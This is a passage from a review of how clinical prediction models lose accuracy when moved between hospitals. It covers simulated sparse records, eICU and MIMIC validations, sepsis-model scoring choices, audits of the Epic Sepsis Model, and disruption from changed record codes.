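Pike then tested whether a model could adapt to records with fewer measurements. These models were trained on eICU data and tested on patients at other eICU hospitals. The table shows the log loss of the pattern model minus that of the trajectory model, so a negative number means that measurement patterns helped. Recalibration means re-estimating the intercept and slope on similarly thinned records, and retraining means fitting the whole model to them.

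| Records available | Model unchanged | Recalibrated | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | −0.0040 | – | – |
| Half the measurements | −0.0007 | −0.0023 | −0.0038 |
| A quarter of the measurements | +0.0050 | −0.0002 | −0.0041 |
| Final 12 hours missing | +0.0180 | +0.0078 | – |

Retraining fully restored the advantage, even with a quarter of the measurements. The patterns were still informative in sparse records, but the original weights suited fuller ones. Recalibration recovered some of the advantage at half the measurements and almost none at a quarter. It can stretch or shift all the predictions together, but it can't account for a long gap now meaning different things for different patients.

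Retraining the pattern model on half the measurements made it worse on complete records by 0.004. Retraining it on a quarter made it worse by 0.018, which was more than the gain from using trajectories instead of snapshots. Retraining once would therefore not be enough for a hospital whose monitoring differs between wards, or between day and night.

A compromise is to combine the two models' predictions. Pike set the weights using 10,909 eICU patients. The weight of the Boston-trained pattern model fell from 0.50 on complete records to 0.26 with half the measurements and 0.09 with a quarter of them. Combining the models did better than recalibrating the pattern model alone at every level of completeness.

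### Random removal and the way doctors omit tests

Statisticians sort missing values into three kinds, which *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (2025) defines by what the chance of a value being missing depends on. A value is missing completely at random if that chance depends on nothing in the data, recorded or not, as when a sample tube breaks. It is missing at random if the chance depends only on recorded data, such as age, and missing not at random if the chance depends on something unrecorded, such as a doctor's impression that the patient looks well. Pike's random thinning removes values completely at random from records whose existing gaps are mostly of the other two kinds.

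In the lactate example, hospital B tests 900 of its 1,000 patients, and 48 of those 900 die. Suppose an experimenter deletes 700 of the results at random to imitate a hospital that tests less. About 11 of the 200 patients who still have a result die, or 5%, nearly the same rate as among the other 800. Hospital A, where doctors choose whom to test, also has 200 results, but 40 of those patients die, or 20%, against 1.25% of the rest. Having a result is therefore a strong warning at hospital A but almost uninformative in the altered records from hospital B. Deleting results at random can only weaken the link between having a result and dying, whereas a real change in testing policy can strengthen it.

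Qian, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Random Missingness*, describe how gaps arise in intensive care records. Nurses may measure a stable patient every four hours by protocol and a deteriorating one far more often. A transfer or an operation can interrupt many measurements at once, and an abnormal result leads to more tests. The researchers compared 11 ways of filling in missing values in records of 48-hour stays, and the best method depended on how they had hidden the values. When they hid a new selection in each round of training, a neural network called SAITS had the smallest average error (0.211). When they hid one fixed selection before training, its error was 0.267 and another method, CSDI, had the smallest (0.237). All the strategies they compared hide values at random, so the experiment does not reproduce the gaps they describe.

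Experiments on past records also can't add measurements that nobody took. They can show what happens when a model built on dense records is applied to sparse ones, but testing a model built on sparse records on dense ones requires new data. The second case could arise when predicting severe injury after a high-energy accident, if a measurement now taken selectively becomes routine (*Prediction with Missing Data*, 2026).

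Much of the apparent improvement in a model for rare hormone-producing tumours came from which follow-up tests doctors had ordered once they suspected a tumour, Se-eun Koo, one of the researchers, told The Pathologist in 2026. Deleting a random share of those results would not remove the clue, because each remaining result would still show that a doctor had suspected a tumour in that patient.

Finally, the recorded outcomes are those of patients whose doctors saw every result that the experimenter later deletes. If staff had skipped three quarters of the measurements, they would have noticed and treated some deteriorations later, and some patients who survived might have died.

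## Comparisons of the same model across hospitals

Most evidence on whether models stay accurate at other hospitals comes from external validation rather than experiments. External validation tests models against real differences between hospitals, including ones nobody would have thought to simulate, but these differences occur together, so their effects are hard to separate.

### Ten American hospitals

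Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, tested models in this way on intensive care stays from 2014 and 2015 in the eICU database. They kept 70,126 stays at 179 hospitals, but compared individual hospitals only among the ten largest, so that each had enough patients. At each of the ten, they fitted a logistic regression to predict death in hospital. Its 14 inputs, taken from the severity score SAPS II, were age, whether the patient was there for planned surgery, and the worst value of each of 12 measurements in the first 24 hours. They then tested each model at the other nine hospitals. Every hospital contributed 1,631 stays, so no model had more data than another.

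At the test hospitals, the median C-statistic was 0.80, and half the results fell between 0.78 and 0.83. The median calibration slope was 0.85, so most models made predictions that were too extreme. A typical model's C-statistic was 0.02 lower, and its slope 0.07 lower, than on held-back patients from its own hospital. But the C-statistic rose by 0.03 or more in a quarter of transfers, and the model from the hospital with the most stays typically lost 0.09 in C-statistic and 0.31 in slope.

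The calibration slopes were typically 0.15 below the ideal, but moving a model to another hospital typically lowered the slope by only 0.07. Roughly half of the miscalibration was therefore present before the models were moved. Each model was trained on about 1,470 patients, which at death rates of 4% to 9% means some 60 to 140 deaths for 14 weights. Overfitting probably explains the miscalibration that was present before the move.

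When Singh and colleagues pooled the hospitals into four regions and trained on 5,000 stays from each, the median slope rose to 0.97 and nearly all of the loss disappeared. This may be because three times as much data reduces overfitting, or because pooling averages out the habits of individual hospitals. The amount of data and the pooling changed together, so the result doesn't support one explanation over the other. A regional average can also hide differences between hospitals in the region.

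The models failed to flag some patients who later died, and the rate of these misses differed between African American, Hispanic and Asian patients, taken as one group, and all other patients. Pooling reduced the typical difference from 9 percentage points when models were moved between hospitals to 4 when they were moved between regions. Sometimes one group had the higher rate and sometimes the other, and the difference did not show in the overall C-statistic or slope.

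To find out what had shifted, Singh and colleagues also tested whether the data from two hospitals could have come from the same distribution. Demographic details, vital signs and laboratory results all differed significantly, both between hospitals and between regions. This does little to show which differences affected the model's accuracy, because every kind of variable differed and, with over a thousand patients per hospital, such a test can detect differences too small to affect a prediction.

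Singh and colleagues then used an algorithm that infers a causal graph from patterns of dependence in the data. In the resulting graphs, the race variable often lay between the hospital or region and the differences in clinical variables. Recorded race can be a proxy for many things missing from the record, such as access to care before admission. The graphs had no variable for the laboratory's analyser or the reason a test was ordered, so the analysis could not have identified either as a source of the differences. Singh and colleagues concluded that hospitals need to document better where their data come from.

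*COMBIO* (2026), a newer study with many more hospitals, describes short formulas that combine a few routine blood tests. Its sepsis formula had a median C-statistic of 0.72 across 125 eICU hospitals, with a quarter of them below 0.69 and a quarter above 0.74. The I² statistic, the share of the variation between hospitals that chance does not explain, was 64%. So the spread that Singh and colleagues saw among ten hospitals was probably not specific to those ten.

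However, the analysis left out 71 of 196 hospitals because it required a minimum number of patients with every test in the formula. Hospitals that order those tests sparingly were the most likely to be excluded, which hides some of the variation in test ordering. Requiring complete tests also selects higher-risk patients within a hospital. Among Boston admissions with all the tests needed for the main comparison of mortality formulas, 6.5% of patients died, compared with 2.4% of all admissions.

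### The same route with opposite results

Researchers often build a model on MIMIC, a database from Boston, and test it on another database, eICU. Models that predict death in patients with sepsis lose different amounts of accuracy in this test, which suggests that a fixed difference between the databases doesn't explain the loss on its own.

*Dynamic prognostic prediction in sepsis using longitudinal blood gas trajectories* reports a C-statistic of 0.79 in Boston and 0.66 in eICU for predictions on day 3, and 0.81 and 0.70 on day 7. The blood gas trends still added 0.04 to 0.06 to the C-statistic of a simpler model in eICU, so the loss was not because the trends were uninformative there. In *Association of early chloride-bicarbonate joint phenotypes with in-hospital mortality*, a Boston model had a C-statistic of 0.79 in 23,824 eICU stays. Its calibration slope was 0.85, the same as the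 median among Singh's ten hospitals, and its intercept of −0.20 means the true odds of death were 18% lower than predicted.

A third model performed better in eICU than in Boston. *Interpretable gradient boosting machine model for predicting in-hospital mortality* covers patients whose sepsis had injured the heart muscle. The C-statistic was 0.75 in Boston, 0.92 in eICU and 0.70 in a Chinese cohort, though the last figure is so imprecise (0.57 to 0.84) that it may not be a decline. The paper suggests that the C-statistic was higher in eICU because its records are more complete and more of its patients died (25.5% against 13.1%). The second reason is weak because the C-statistic does not depend on the death rate, although a higher death rate may accompany a wider range of severity, which could raise the C-statistic. A gain of 0.17 is so large that the first thing to check is whether the two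 databases identify these patients and record the inputs in the same way.

### From Boston to Berlin, and the effect of scoring

Sepsis warning models have a further complication. They recalculate the risk every hour, so each patient has many predictions, and researchers have to choose which ones to score. Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, compared three ways of choosing:

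- Continuous scoring counts every hour, and treats an hour as positive if sepsis begins within the next six.
- Fixed-horizon scoring counts one prediction per patient, made six hours before sepsis begins.
- Peak scoring counts the highest prediction of the stay before sepsis begins.

A neural network trained on MIMIC was run unchanged on 40,132 stays from 2012 to 2021 in eight intensive care units of a Berlin university hospital. With continuous scoring, its C-statistic was 0.84 in Boston and 0.67 in Berlin. Peak scoring gave a similar figure for Berlin, but fixed-horizon scoring gave 0.61.

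The measured loss of accuracy depends partly on where researchers end the records of patients who never develop sepsis, since these patients have no onset time. Records that run until discharge include the final hours, when patients are stable and easy to recognize as low-risk. Matching instead cuts each of these records at the time when a randomly chosen patient with sepsis fell ill. It lowered the Boston C-statistic by 0.06 with continuous scoring and by 0.14 with a fixed horizon, but hardly changed the Berlin figures. With continuous scoring, the loss on moving to Berlin was therefore 0.17 without matching and 0.11 with it, a figure that *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* also reports. Matching removed about a third of the apparent loss.

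Peak scoring has a different flaw, because longer stays give more chances for a high prediction. If a healthy patient's prediction has a 1% chance of crossing the alarm threshold in any hour, independently of other hours, the chance of at least one false alarm is 21% in a one-day stay and 82% in a seven-day stay. If patients without sepsis have longer records, the model seems worse at distinguishing them from patients with sepsis. Matching raised the Berlin C-statistic by 0.08 under peak scoring.

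Losses from two papers are therefore comparable only if the models were scored the same way. In an earlier study by the same group, models moved from Boston lost 0.07 in Bern and 0.09 in Amsterdam. We cannot conclude from these figures and the 0.17 loss in Berlin that Berlin is about twice as different from Boston as Bern and Amsterdam are.

The remaining loss of 0.11 has many possible causes. In Boston, sepsis required antibiotics, a laboratory culture and signs of failing organs. The Berlin data had no culture results, so Do and colleagues counted an infection when a patient received antibiotics for at least three days. Only 74% of the Boston patients with sepsis had antibiotics for that long, so about a quarter of them would probably not have counted in Berlin. The patients and their treatment also differed, with 43% of Berlin patients receiving drugs to raise their blood pressure, against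 13% in Boston.

Test ordering could also have contributed. The network had an extra input for each of its 52 variables to show whether the value was missing, and Do and colleagues acknowledge that such inputs may capture one hospital's practices. A plain logistic regression did worse than the network in Boston but matched or beat it in Berlin for some prediction times. This is consistent with part of the network's advantage coming from practices specific to Boston, but the study did not test this.

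At a threshold that caught 80% of sepsis cases, patients without sepsis set off an alarm every four hours on average in Boston and every 1.8 hours in Berlin, a difference that would be obvious to staff. Calibration is harder to judge because Do and colleagues refitted the predictions to Berlin data before assessing it. The reasonable calibration they found therefore does not describe the model before refitting.

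*Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock* tested a model developed on MIMIC on an Amsterdam database. Like Singh and colleagues, it compared the distributions of the inputs, and it found systematic differences between the two databases. The comparison used each patient's average over time, which discards how often staff took each measurement, so it could not have shown a difference in test ordering. One of the model's inputs was antibiotic treatment, which varies with doctors' prescribing habits as well as with patients' illness.

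### A cholesterol model and three makes of analyser

Most comparisons do not record the laboratory's equipment, but Orhan, Deniz and colleagues (2026) focus on it in *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Learning Models and Conventional Formulas for LDL Cholesterol*. Their model estimates a laboratory value, LDL cholesterol, instead of a probability, so it is not strictly a clinical prediction model, but the same problem arises when it is used at another hospital. LDL cholesterol is the type that doctors try to lower to prevent heart disease. Laboratories can measure it directly or, more cheaply, estimate it from total cholesterol, HDL cholesterol and triglycerides.

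Orhan and colleagues trained a model that adds up the outputs of many decision trees on 11,681 patients from an Istanbul hospital with a Roche analyser. They ran it unchanged on patients from three other hospitals, each with a different make or installation of analyser. Errors are in mg/dL, and a negative average error means the estimates were too low.

| Analyser | Patients | Average size of error | Average error | Standard deviation of errors |
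|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roche (where the model was built) | 11,681 | 14.7 | 0.0 | 20.2 |
| Roche (another hospital) | 2,957 | 17.8 | −1.1 | 23.7 |
| Beckman | 3,986 | 30.8 | −26.2 | 24.4 |
| Siemens | 18,244 | 16.9 | +2.5 | 33.6 |

The typical error at the Beckman hospital was twice that in the original data, although the abstract calls the model's performance stable across platforms. The errors there were no more scattered than at the second Roche hospital, but they were centred 25 mg/dL lower, as a difference in calibration between two machines would produce. At the Siemens hospital, the average error was small but the scatter was the widest of all.

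Two older published equations also had average errors that were 32 and 36 mg/dL lower at the Beckman hospital than at the second Roche one. These equations were not fitted to the Istanbul data, so they could not have overfitted to it. The lower errors therefore came from a change in the relation between the measured LDL and the other three results, not from a problem specific to the model.

An assay that reads LDL high would have that effect. Each hospital's own analyser supplied both the inputs and the "true" LDL value, so a change of machine can move either, and no reference method was available to show which result was right. Average LDL at the Beckman hospital was 159 mg/dL, against 123 where the model was built, and median HDL was 44 against 32. These differences may come partly from the machine and partly from the patients. There was only one Beckman hospital, so any effect of the analyser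 can't be separated from the effects of the hospital's other features. Running samples from the same patients on both machines would have shown how much the analyser contributed.

Correcting the estimates with local data, by an amount that varied with triglyceride level, reduced the average size of the error at the Beckman hospital to 8.7 in patients whose data were not used to fit the correction. This was smaller than the model's error at the hospital where it was developed. A constant shift could not have reduced the error this much because it would have left the scatter unchanged, so the mismatch must also have depended on triglycerides.

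Test ordering also shaped the data. The Istanbul laboratory measures LDL directly in everyone with triglycerides of 400 mg/dL or more, but in other patients only if a doctor requests it. As a result, 92% of the patients in the model's data had very high triglycerides, and its accuracy in ordinary patients depends on fewer than a thousand cases.

### Lung surgery in Shanghai and Seoul

In *Prolonged Length of Stay After Lung Resection*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a model on 536 patients at a Shanghai hospital to predict which ones would stay more than four days after lung surgery. They tested it on 184 later patients there and on 626 patients in Seoul, which let them compare its performance over time and in a different place.

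| Test patients | C-statistic | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, 2025 | 0.72 | 1.11 |
| Seoul | 0.62 | 0.57 |

These figures are for a model without blood pressure. A second version added four summaries of blood pressure during the operation, but the two hospitals recorded blood pressure very differently. In Shanghai, the system stored one reading every five minutes, and anaesthetists corrected the faulty ones. In Seoul, the monitor stored readings seconds apart, and the researchers discarded the 8% that were implausible. Patients' longest spell of low pressure lasted a median of 2.2 minutes in Seoul and zero in Shanghai. Part of that gap comes from the recording, since a 2.2-minute spell has a 44% chance of including a reading when readings are five minutes apart.

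The evidence suggests that this mismatch did not cause the loss of accuracy. The version without blood pressure lost almost as much accuracy as the version with it, which had a C-statistic of 0.615 in Seoul. When Zhu and colleagues converted the Seoul recordings to five-minute values, 71% of patients had no low blood pressure, close to the 68% in Shanghai, but the blood pressure inputs still did not help.

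The C-statistic was lower in Seoul because the same predictions were less closely related to how long patients stayed, not because the patients were more alike in predicted risk. In the normal approximation used earlier for case mix, the C-statistic is Φ(b × s / √2), where b is the calibration slope and s is the standard deviation of the linear predictor within each outcome group. The C-statistics and calibration slopes imply an s of about 0.74 for the later Shanghai patients and 0.78 for those in Seoul, so predicted risk varied no less in Seoul.

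That still leaves several possible explanations. Surgeons removed a whole lobe of the lung in 53% of the Seoul patients and 13% of the Shanghai patients, and 61% of the Seoul patients went to intensive care, compared with 13% in Shanghai. Blood loss was missing for a third of the Seoul patients and for none in Shanghai. The outcome may also have been measured differently. Seoul timed stays to the second, from the end of the operation to discharge, but nobody had documented when the Shanghai count began or how it was rounded. A stay of 4.3 days counts as prolonged in Seoul, but would not in Shanghai if the hospital rounded it to 4. Hospitals also differ in when they send patients home.

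Overfitting is a weaker explanation than the small sample suggests. Zhu and colleagues calculated that they needed about 1,480 patients to build the model, and they had 536. But overfitting should also have lowered the slope for the later Shanghai patients, where it was above 1, though with a wide interval (0.70 to 1.60). The researchers do not claim to know how much each difference contributed.

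### Ninety hospitals in Ontario

An older Canadian study looks much more favourable to using a model across hospitals. Austin, van Klaveren and colleagues (2017), in *Validation of prediction models*, studied 14,857 patients admitted with heart failure to 90 Ontario hospitals between 1999 and 2005. They fitted one model, which predicts death within a year from 11 inputs, to all the patients rather than moving a model from one hospital to another. They then let parts of it vary by hospital, which shows directly whether the constant or the weights differ.

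The model's constant varied between hospitals. For a patient with average age, blood pressure, breathing rate and urea and none of the other risk factors, the risk of death was between 17% and 29% at 95% of hospitals. A single model for all hospitals would predict 22% for each of these patients. The odds of death in similar patients also fell by 11% between the two periods of the study.

The weights barely varied between hospitals or over time. Austin and colleagues could test the weights of nine of the 11 inputs for differences between hospitals, and only the weight for low sodium showed a difference (p = 0.01). If the nine tests were independent, there would be about an 8% chance of at least one result that strong even if no weights differed. Over time, only the weight for cirrhosis changed, and with 11 tests, at least one result as strong as that would occur by chance about a quarter of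 the time.

Still, "stable" overstates it a little. When Austin and colleagues let the slope of the whole linear predictor vary, it ranged from 0.76 to 1.26 across 95% of hospitals, and the variation was barely significant. At a hospital with a slope of 0.76, a patient with predicted odds nine times those of an average patient would actually have odds about five times as high as the average patient's. They also warn that even a data set of this size may be too small to detect variation in the weights.

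Data collection probably explains much of the contrast with the other studies. Trained nurses extracted the same items from the charts at every hospital, so the data did not depend on local codes or software. Sodium counted as low below 136 mEq/L and haemoglobin below 10 g/dL, whatever the local reference range. Staff record most of the inputs for nearly every patient on admission, which leaves little room for differences in test ordering. All the hospitals also belonged to one province's health system. The study therefore removed or reduced three of the four sources of difference. Most of the remaining variation was in baseline risk, which could reflect how well patients were treated or how sick they were in ways the inputs missed.

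This is only suggestive, because no one ran the same model on routinely extracted records from the same hospitals. That comparison would show how much of the usual instability comes from record-keeping.

### Why the cause stays hidden

Comparing a model's performance at two hospitals yields one or two numbers, such as the changes in C-statistic and slope. Differences in patient mix, test ordering, measurement or reference ranges can change these numbers, and so can overfitting, the definition of the outcome and the quality of treatment. Adding hospitals helps less than one would expect, because patients, analysers and habits all change together from one hospital to the next. To separate their effects, researchers need hospitals known to share one feature and differ in another. For this reason, Pike proposes comparing hospitals whose monitoring practices are on record.

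*Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) scores each patient at a new hospital by how much they differ from the model's original patients. Prediction error increased with this difference at every hospital tested. The ordinary comparison had suggested that the model transferred poorly, but the results were different among patients who resembled the original ones. These findings suggest that patient mix contributes to the loss of accuracy. However, the scores come from recorded data, so a patient whose creatinine reads high because of the local assay will also look unlike the original patients.

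These comparisons also rely on few data sources, since only the cholesterol, lung surgery and heart failure studies used neither MIMIC nor eICU. Anything unusual about the Boston laboratory or its ordering habits enters every model built there, so ten failures of Boston models elsewhere are not ten independent findings. The eICU stays date from 2014 and 2015 and come from American hospitals that had joined a remote monitoring programme. Nearly all of them precede the SEP-1 rules, which increased lactate testing, so a model's accuracy on them does not show how it would perform after that change.

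Some external validations use data from the same hospital that supplied the training data. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A machine learning model for in-hospital mortality prediction*, built a model on 1,226 patients from MIMIC-IV and counted 962 patients from MIMIC-III, an older version of the same database, as an external test. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* points out that the two versions come from the same institution and cover overlapping years, so the MIMIC-III test is not an independent replication. Some patients may be in both versions. The only other hospital data in Wang's study came from a local cohort of 280 patients.

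## Audits of models in use and surveys of validation practice

In the comparisons described so far, researchers ran models on stored records. Hundreds of American hospitals also run prediction models on their current patients, and researchers can audit these models by comparing the scores the hospitals' software produced with the patients' outcomes.

The best-documented case is the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems released in 2018. In 2021, 56% of US hospitals and health systems were using Epic's software. The original version of the model is a logistic regression built on pooled data from three health systems that Epic did not name. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold the hospital chooses.

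### The audit at Michigan

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* summarizes an audit of the Epic Sepsis Model that Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others published in 2021. The audit covered nearly 40,000 hospitalizations in 2018 and 2019 and found a C-statistic of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model sent an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It also missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic disputed the study.

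The model may have been less accurate at Michigan because Michigan was not one of the three health systems that supplied its data. But the auditors also defined sepsis differently. Epic counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The auditors used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but argued that billing varies between hospitals and that clinicians miss some cases.

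Two findings support the idea that the definition matters. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite another audit of the original model that used diagnosis codes and found a C-statistic of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. They also tested the effect directly on the model's second version, using 198,494 patient visits to a Boston-area hospital system. They judged the same scores by three definitions:

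| Definition | Patients with sepsis | C-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| SEP-1, from Medicare's quality measure | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3, the usual research definition | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event, the CDC's surveillance definition | 3,881 | 0.85 |

Changing only the definition changed the C-statistic by 0.09, while the gap between Epic's figures and the Michigan audit was 0.13 to 0.20. All three definitions use clinical data, so using billing codes instead might have changed the C-statistic more.

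### Scores from before doctors act

A sepsis alert is most useful before a doctor suspects sepsis. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested the original model on 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations, including 3,766 with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, a clinician had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The model uses antibiotics as an input, so its score can rise because a doctor has already acted, much as a model can learn from the timing of test orders.

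| Scores counted | C-statistic | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any order that suggested sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Every row uses the same definition of sepsis. Between the first two rows, changing only the cut-off time for counting scores lowered the C-statistic by 0.25, more than the gap between Epic's result and its auditors' result. This does not prove that timing caused that gap. If Epic had stopped counting scores when a clinician intervened, the comparable Michigan figure would be 0.47, and the gap would be wider.

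The figure of 0.47 may also understate the Epic model's accuracy. Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any orders. Its C-statistic fell from 0.60 to 0.51 under the same change of cut-off, so more than half of the Epic model's fall of 0.15 could come from having less information early in a stay. The researchers also used each patient's highest score, which, as in the Berlin comparison, lowers the C-statistic if patients without sepsis have longer records. Patients with sepsis met the criteria a median of five hours after admission, while the others stayed a median of 86 hours. This difference could explain why the result was worse than guessing.

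### Hospitals audited in the same way

The model's accuracy varies between hospitals even when researchers apply the same definition of sepsis, so the definition is not the whole explanation. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarizes a 2023 study by Patrick Lyons and others of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals in one network. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several health conditions and more patients with cancer. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other illness in sicker patients, which would be a spectrum effect. But these characteristics probably occur together in large referral hospitals, and nine hospitals are too few to separate their effects.

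Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) provide clearer evidence in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Using the Sepsis-3 definition at four health systems, they found that the original model's C-statistic ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, a spread as large as the gap between Epic's figures and the Michigan audit's. They also note that several earlier validations found poor discrimination and calibration, including *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024), which covered two county emergency departments. Both explanations for the Michigan result therefore seem partly right, though these audits can't show how much each contributed.

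### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It adds up the outputs of many decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. Epic trained it with sepsis defined by the Sepsis-3 criteria instead of billing codes. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organizations still used the original. The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues covers 227,091 encounters at four health systems, just after each had tuned the new version to local data and switched to it.

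| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-statistic | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Median stay, days | 0.9 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Score threshold that flags 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

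The new version did better than the original at every site, but the sites still differed after local tuning. A score threshold of 14 at Michigan flagged the same share of sepsis cases as a threshold of 37 at Emory.

Some of the variation in C-statistic probably comes from patient mix. The model did best at the two sites where most encounters were short. In the Boston-area data, 68% of patients went home from the emergency department, and they are easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. The C-statistic under Sepsis-3 was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. Comparing the new version's C-statistics of 0.82 to 0.92 with the 0.63 from 2021 would be misleading because the earlier audit covered only hospitalizations.

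The last row of the table shows how the timing of blood tests limits a model. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no complete blood count, because those scores are too variable. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. If the model flags 60% of the remaining cases, it gives a usable warning in about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory. A hospital could raise this percentage by drawing and testing blood sooner, without changing the model.

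The new version's accuracy seems to depend less on doctors having already acted. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the C-statistics fell by about 0.02. The Boston-area results are more mixed. Excluding scores after the first antibiotic or culture order did not lower the C-statistic under Sepsis-3, but excluding scores after the first lactate order lowered it from 0.89 to 0.75.

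An alert can also come before the official onset of sepsis but after clinicians would have started treatment. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and would have started antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before Sepsis-3 onset. The median correct alert came 10.3 hours before onset in Oregon, but only 1.9 hours before onset at Emory.

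Measured accuracy also depends on the scoring method, as in the Berlin comparison. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) covers 31,951 hospitalizations at three Massachusetts hospitals that ran the new version without local tuning. With one score per patient, the C-statistic was 0.86 and 14.5% of flagged patients had sepsis. Scoring each hour's prediction on whether sepsis began in the next eight hours gave a C-statistic of 0.62, and 4% of alerts were correct. In a simulation that silenced further alerts for eight hours after each one, the C-statistic fell to 0.53.

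Other studies that scored every prediction found higher C-statistics, from 0.75 to 0.85. Their hospitals had tuned the model, but the way the C-statistic was calculated may also explain some of the difference. Tuttle and colleagues calculated a C-statistic for each hour of the stay and averaged them. This average leaves out any accuracy a model gains by giving higher scores soon after arrival, when most sepsis begins.

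Models for conditions other than sepsis can also do worse than hospitals might expect. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, 2023) reports that another commercial model, which predicts patient deterioration, had only modest accuracy that varied between demographic groups.

### When the record system changes

A hospital can also disrupt a model by replacing the software that supplies its inputs. In 2008 the Boston hospital whose records make up the MIMIC database changed its intensive care record system, and nearly every measurement got a new code. Heart rate, for example, went from item 211 to item 220045, so a model that used the old code would no longer receive heart rates.

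Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, measured how much accuracy models lose over time. The public version of MIMIC hides the dates of care, so they obtained permission to see the year of each stay. They trained models on 181 laboratory results and vital signs from the first 24 hours of 21,877 stays, then tested them on later years. The C-statistic of a random forest that predicted death fell by up to 0.29. Even retraining each year on all earlier records did not quickly restore most models' accuracy, because those records still mostly used the old codes.

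The researchers then grouped the 181 items by hand into 68 clinical concepts, so that both heart rate codes fed the same input. This reduced the largest fall to 0.06. Grouping the items automatically by their descriptions worked less well. The manual groups also combined glucose results from finger-prick, serum and whole-blood tests, which do not always agree, but any harm from this was small compared with the benefit of keeping the inputs connected.

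Studies that mix patients from all years in their training and test data would miss this problem, because both sets contain both kinds of code. Billing codes can cause a similar problem. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* describes a model for heart failure and stroke trained on data up to 2013. The model's accuracy declined gradually, then fell rapidly between October and December 2015, when American hospitals switched to a new set of diagnosis codes.

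Both results come from past records, not from models that doctors were using when the codes changed. A hospital that replaced its software today would have to reconnect a live model's inputs, and staff would probably notice if all of them disappeared. They could more easily miss a change to the code, unit or assay of a single laboratory test, a case neither study tested.

### What audits and retrospective comparisons can each show

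Audits test a model with the inputs it receives in use, including blood counts that arrive late and results filed under locally chosen laboratory codes. They also show how many alerts staff have to handle and how early the alerts arrive. A retrospective study may miss these problems if researchers clean the data first or use results that would not yet have reached the software.

A model in use can change the outcomes that auditors use to judge it. Under Sepsis-3, a patient needs a culture and antibiotics to count as having a suspected infection. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, it can turn a doubtful case into a correct prediction. If an alert leads to treatment that prevents organ failure, it may count as a false alarm. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived, but all four health systems had already been using alerts from the original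 model, so the study does not show what rates would have been without any alerts. The studies at the Boston-area system and the three Massachusetts hospitals kept the model from influencing care by hiding its scores from clinicians.

Retrospective studies make it easier to find the cause of a loss, because researchers can change the inputs, refit the model or test it on different patients. Gulati, Brazil and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical Prediction Models for Primary Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease*, tested 63 published models on participants in four large clinical trials. The median C-statistic fell from 0.77 in the original data to 0.63. For each model, they calculated the C-statistic it would have had in the trial if all its predicted risks were correct. About half of the loss was the fall to that level, caused by trial participants being more alike than the original patients, and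 the other half came from errors in the model.

This method needs predicted probabilities, but Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 from the new Epic model does not mean a 60% risk, so auditors would first have to convert the scores into risks.

*Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals* describes a study in which a hospital's software logged the data from each live prediction request, and the researchers then ran models from other hospitals on the same requests. This let them compare the models on data as it reached the live system, without installing the other hospitals' models or letting their predictions affect care.

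### How often anyone checks

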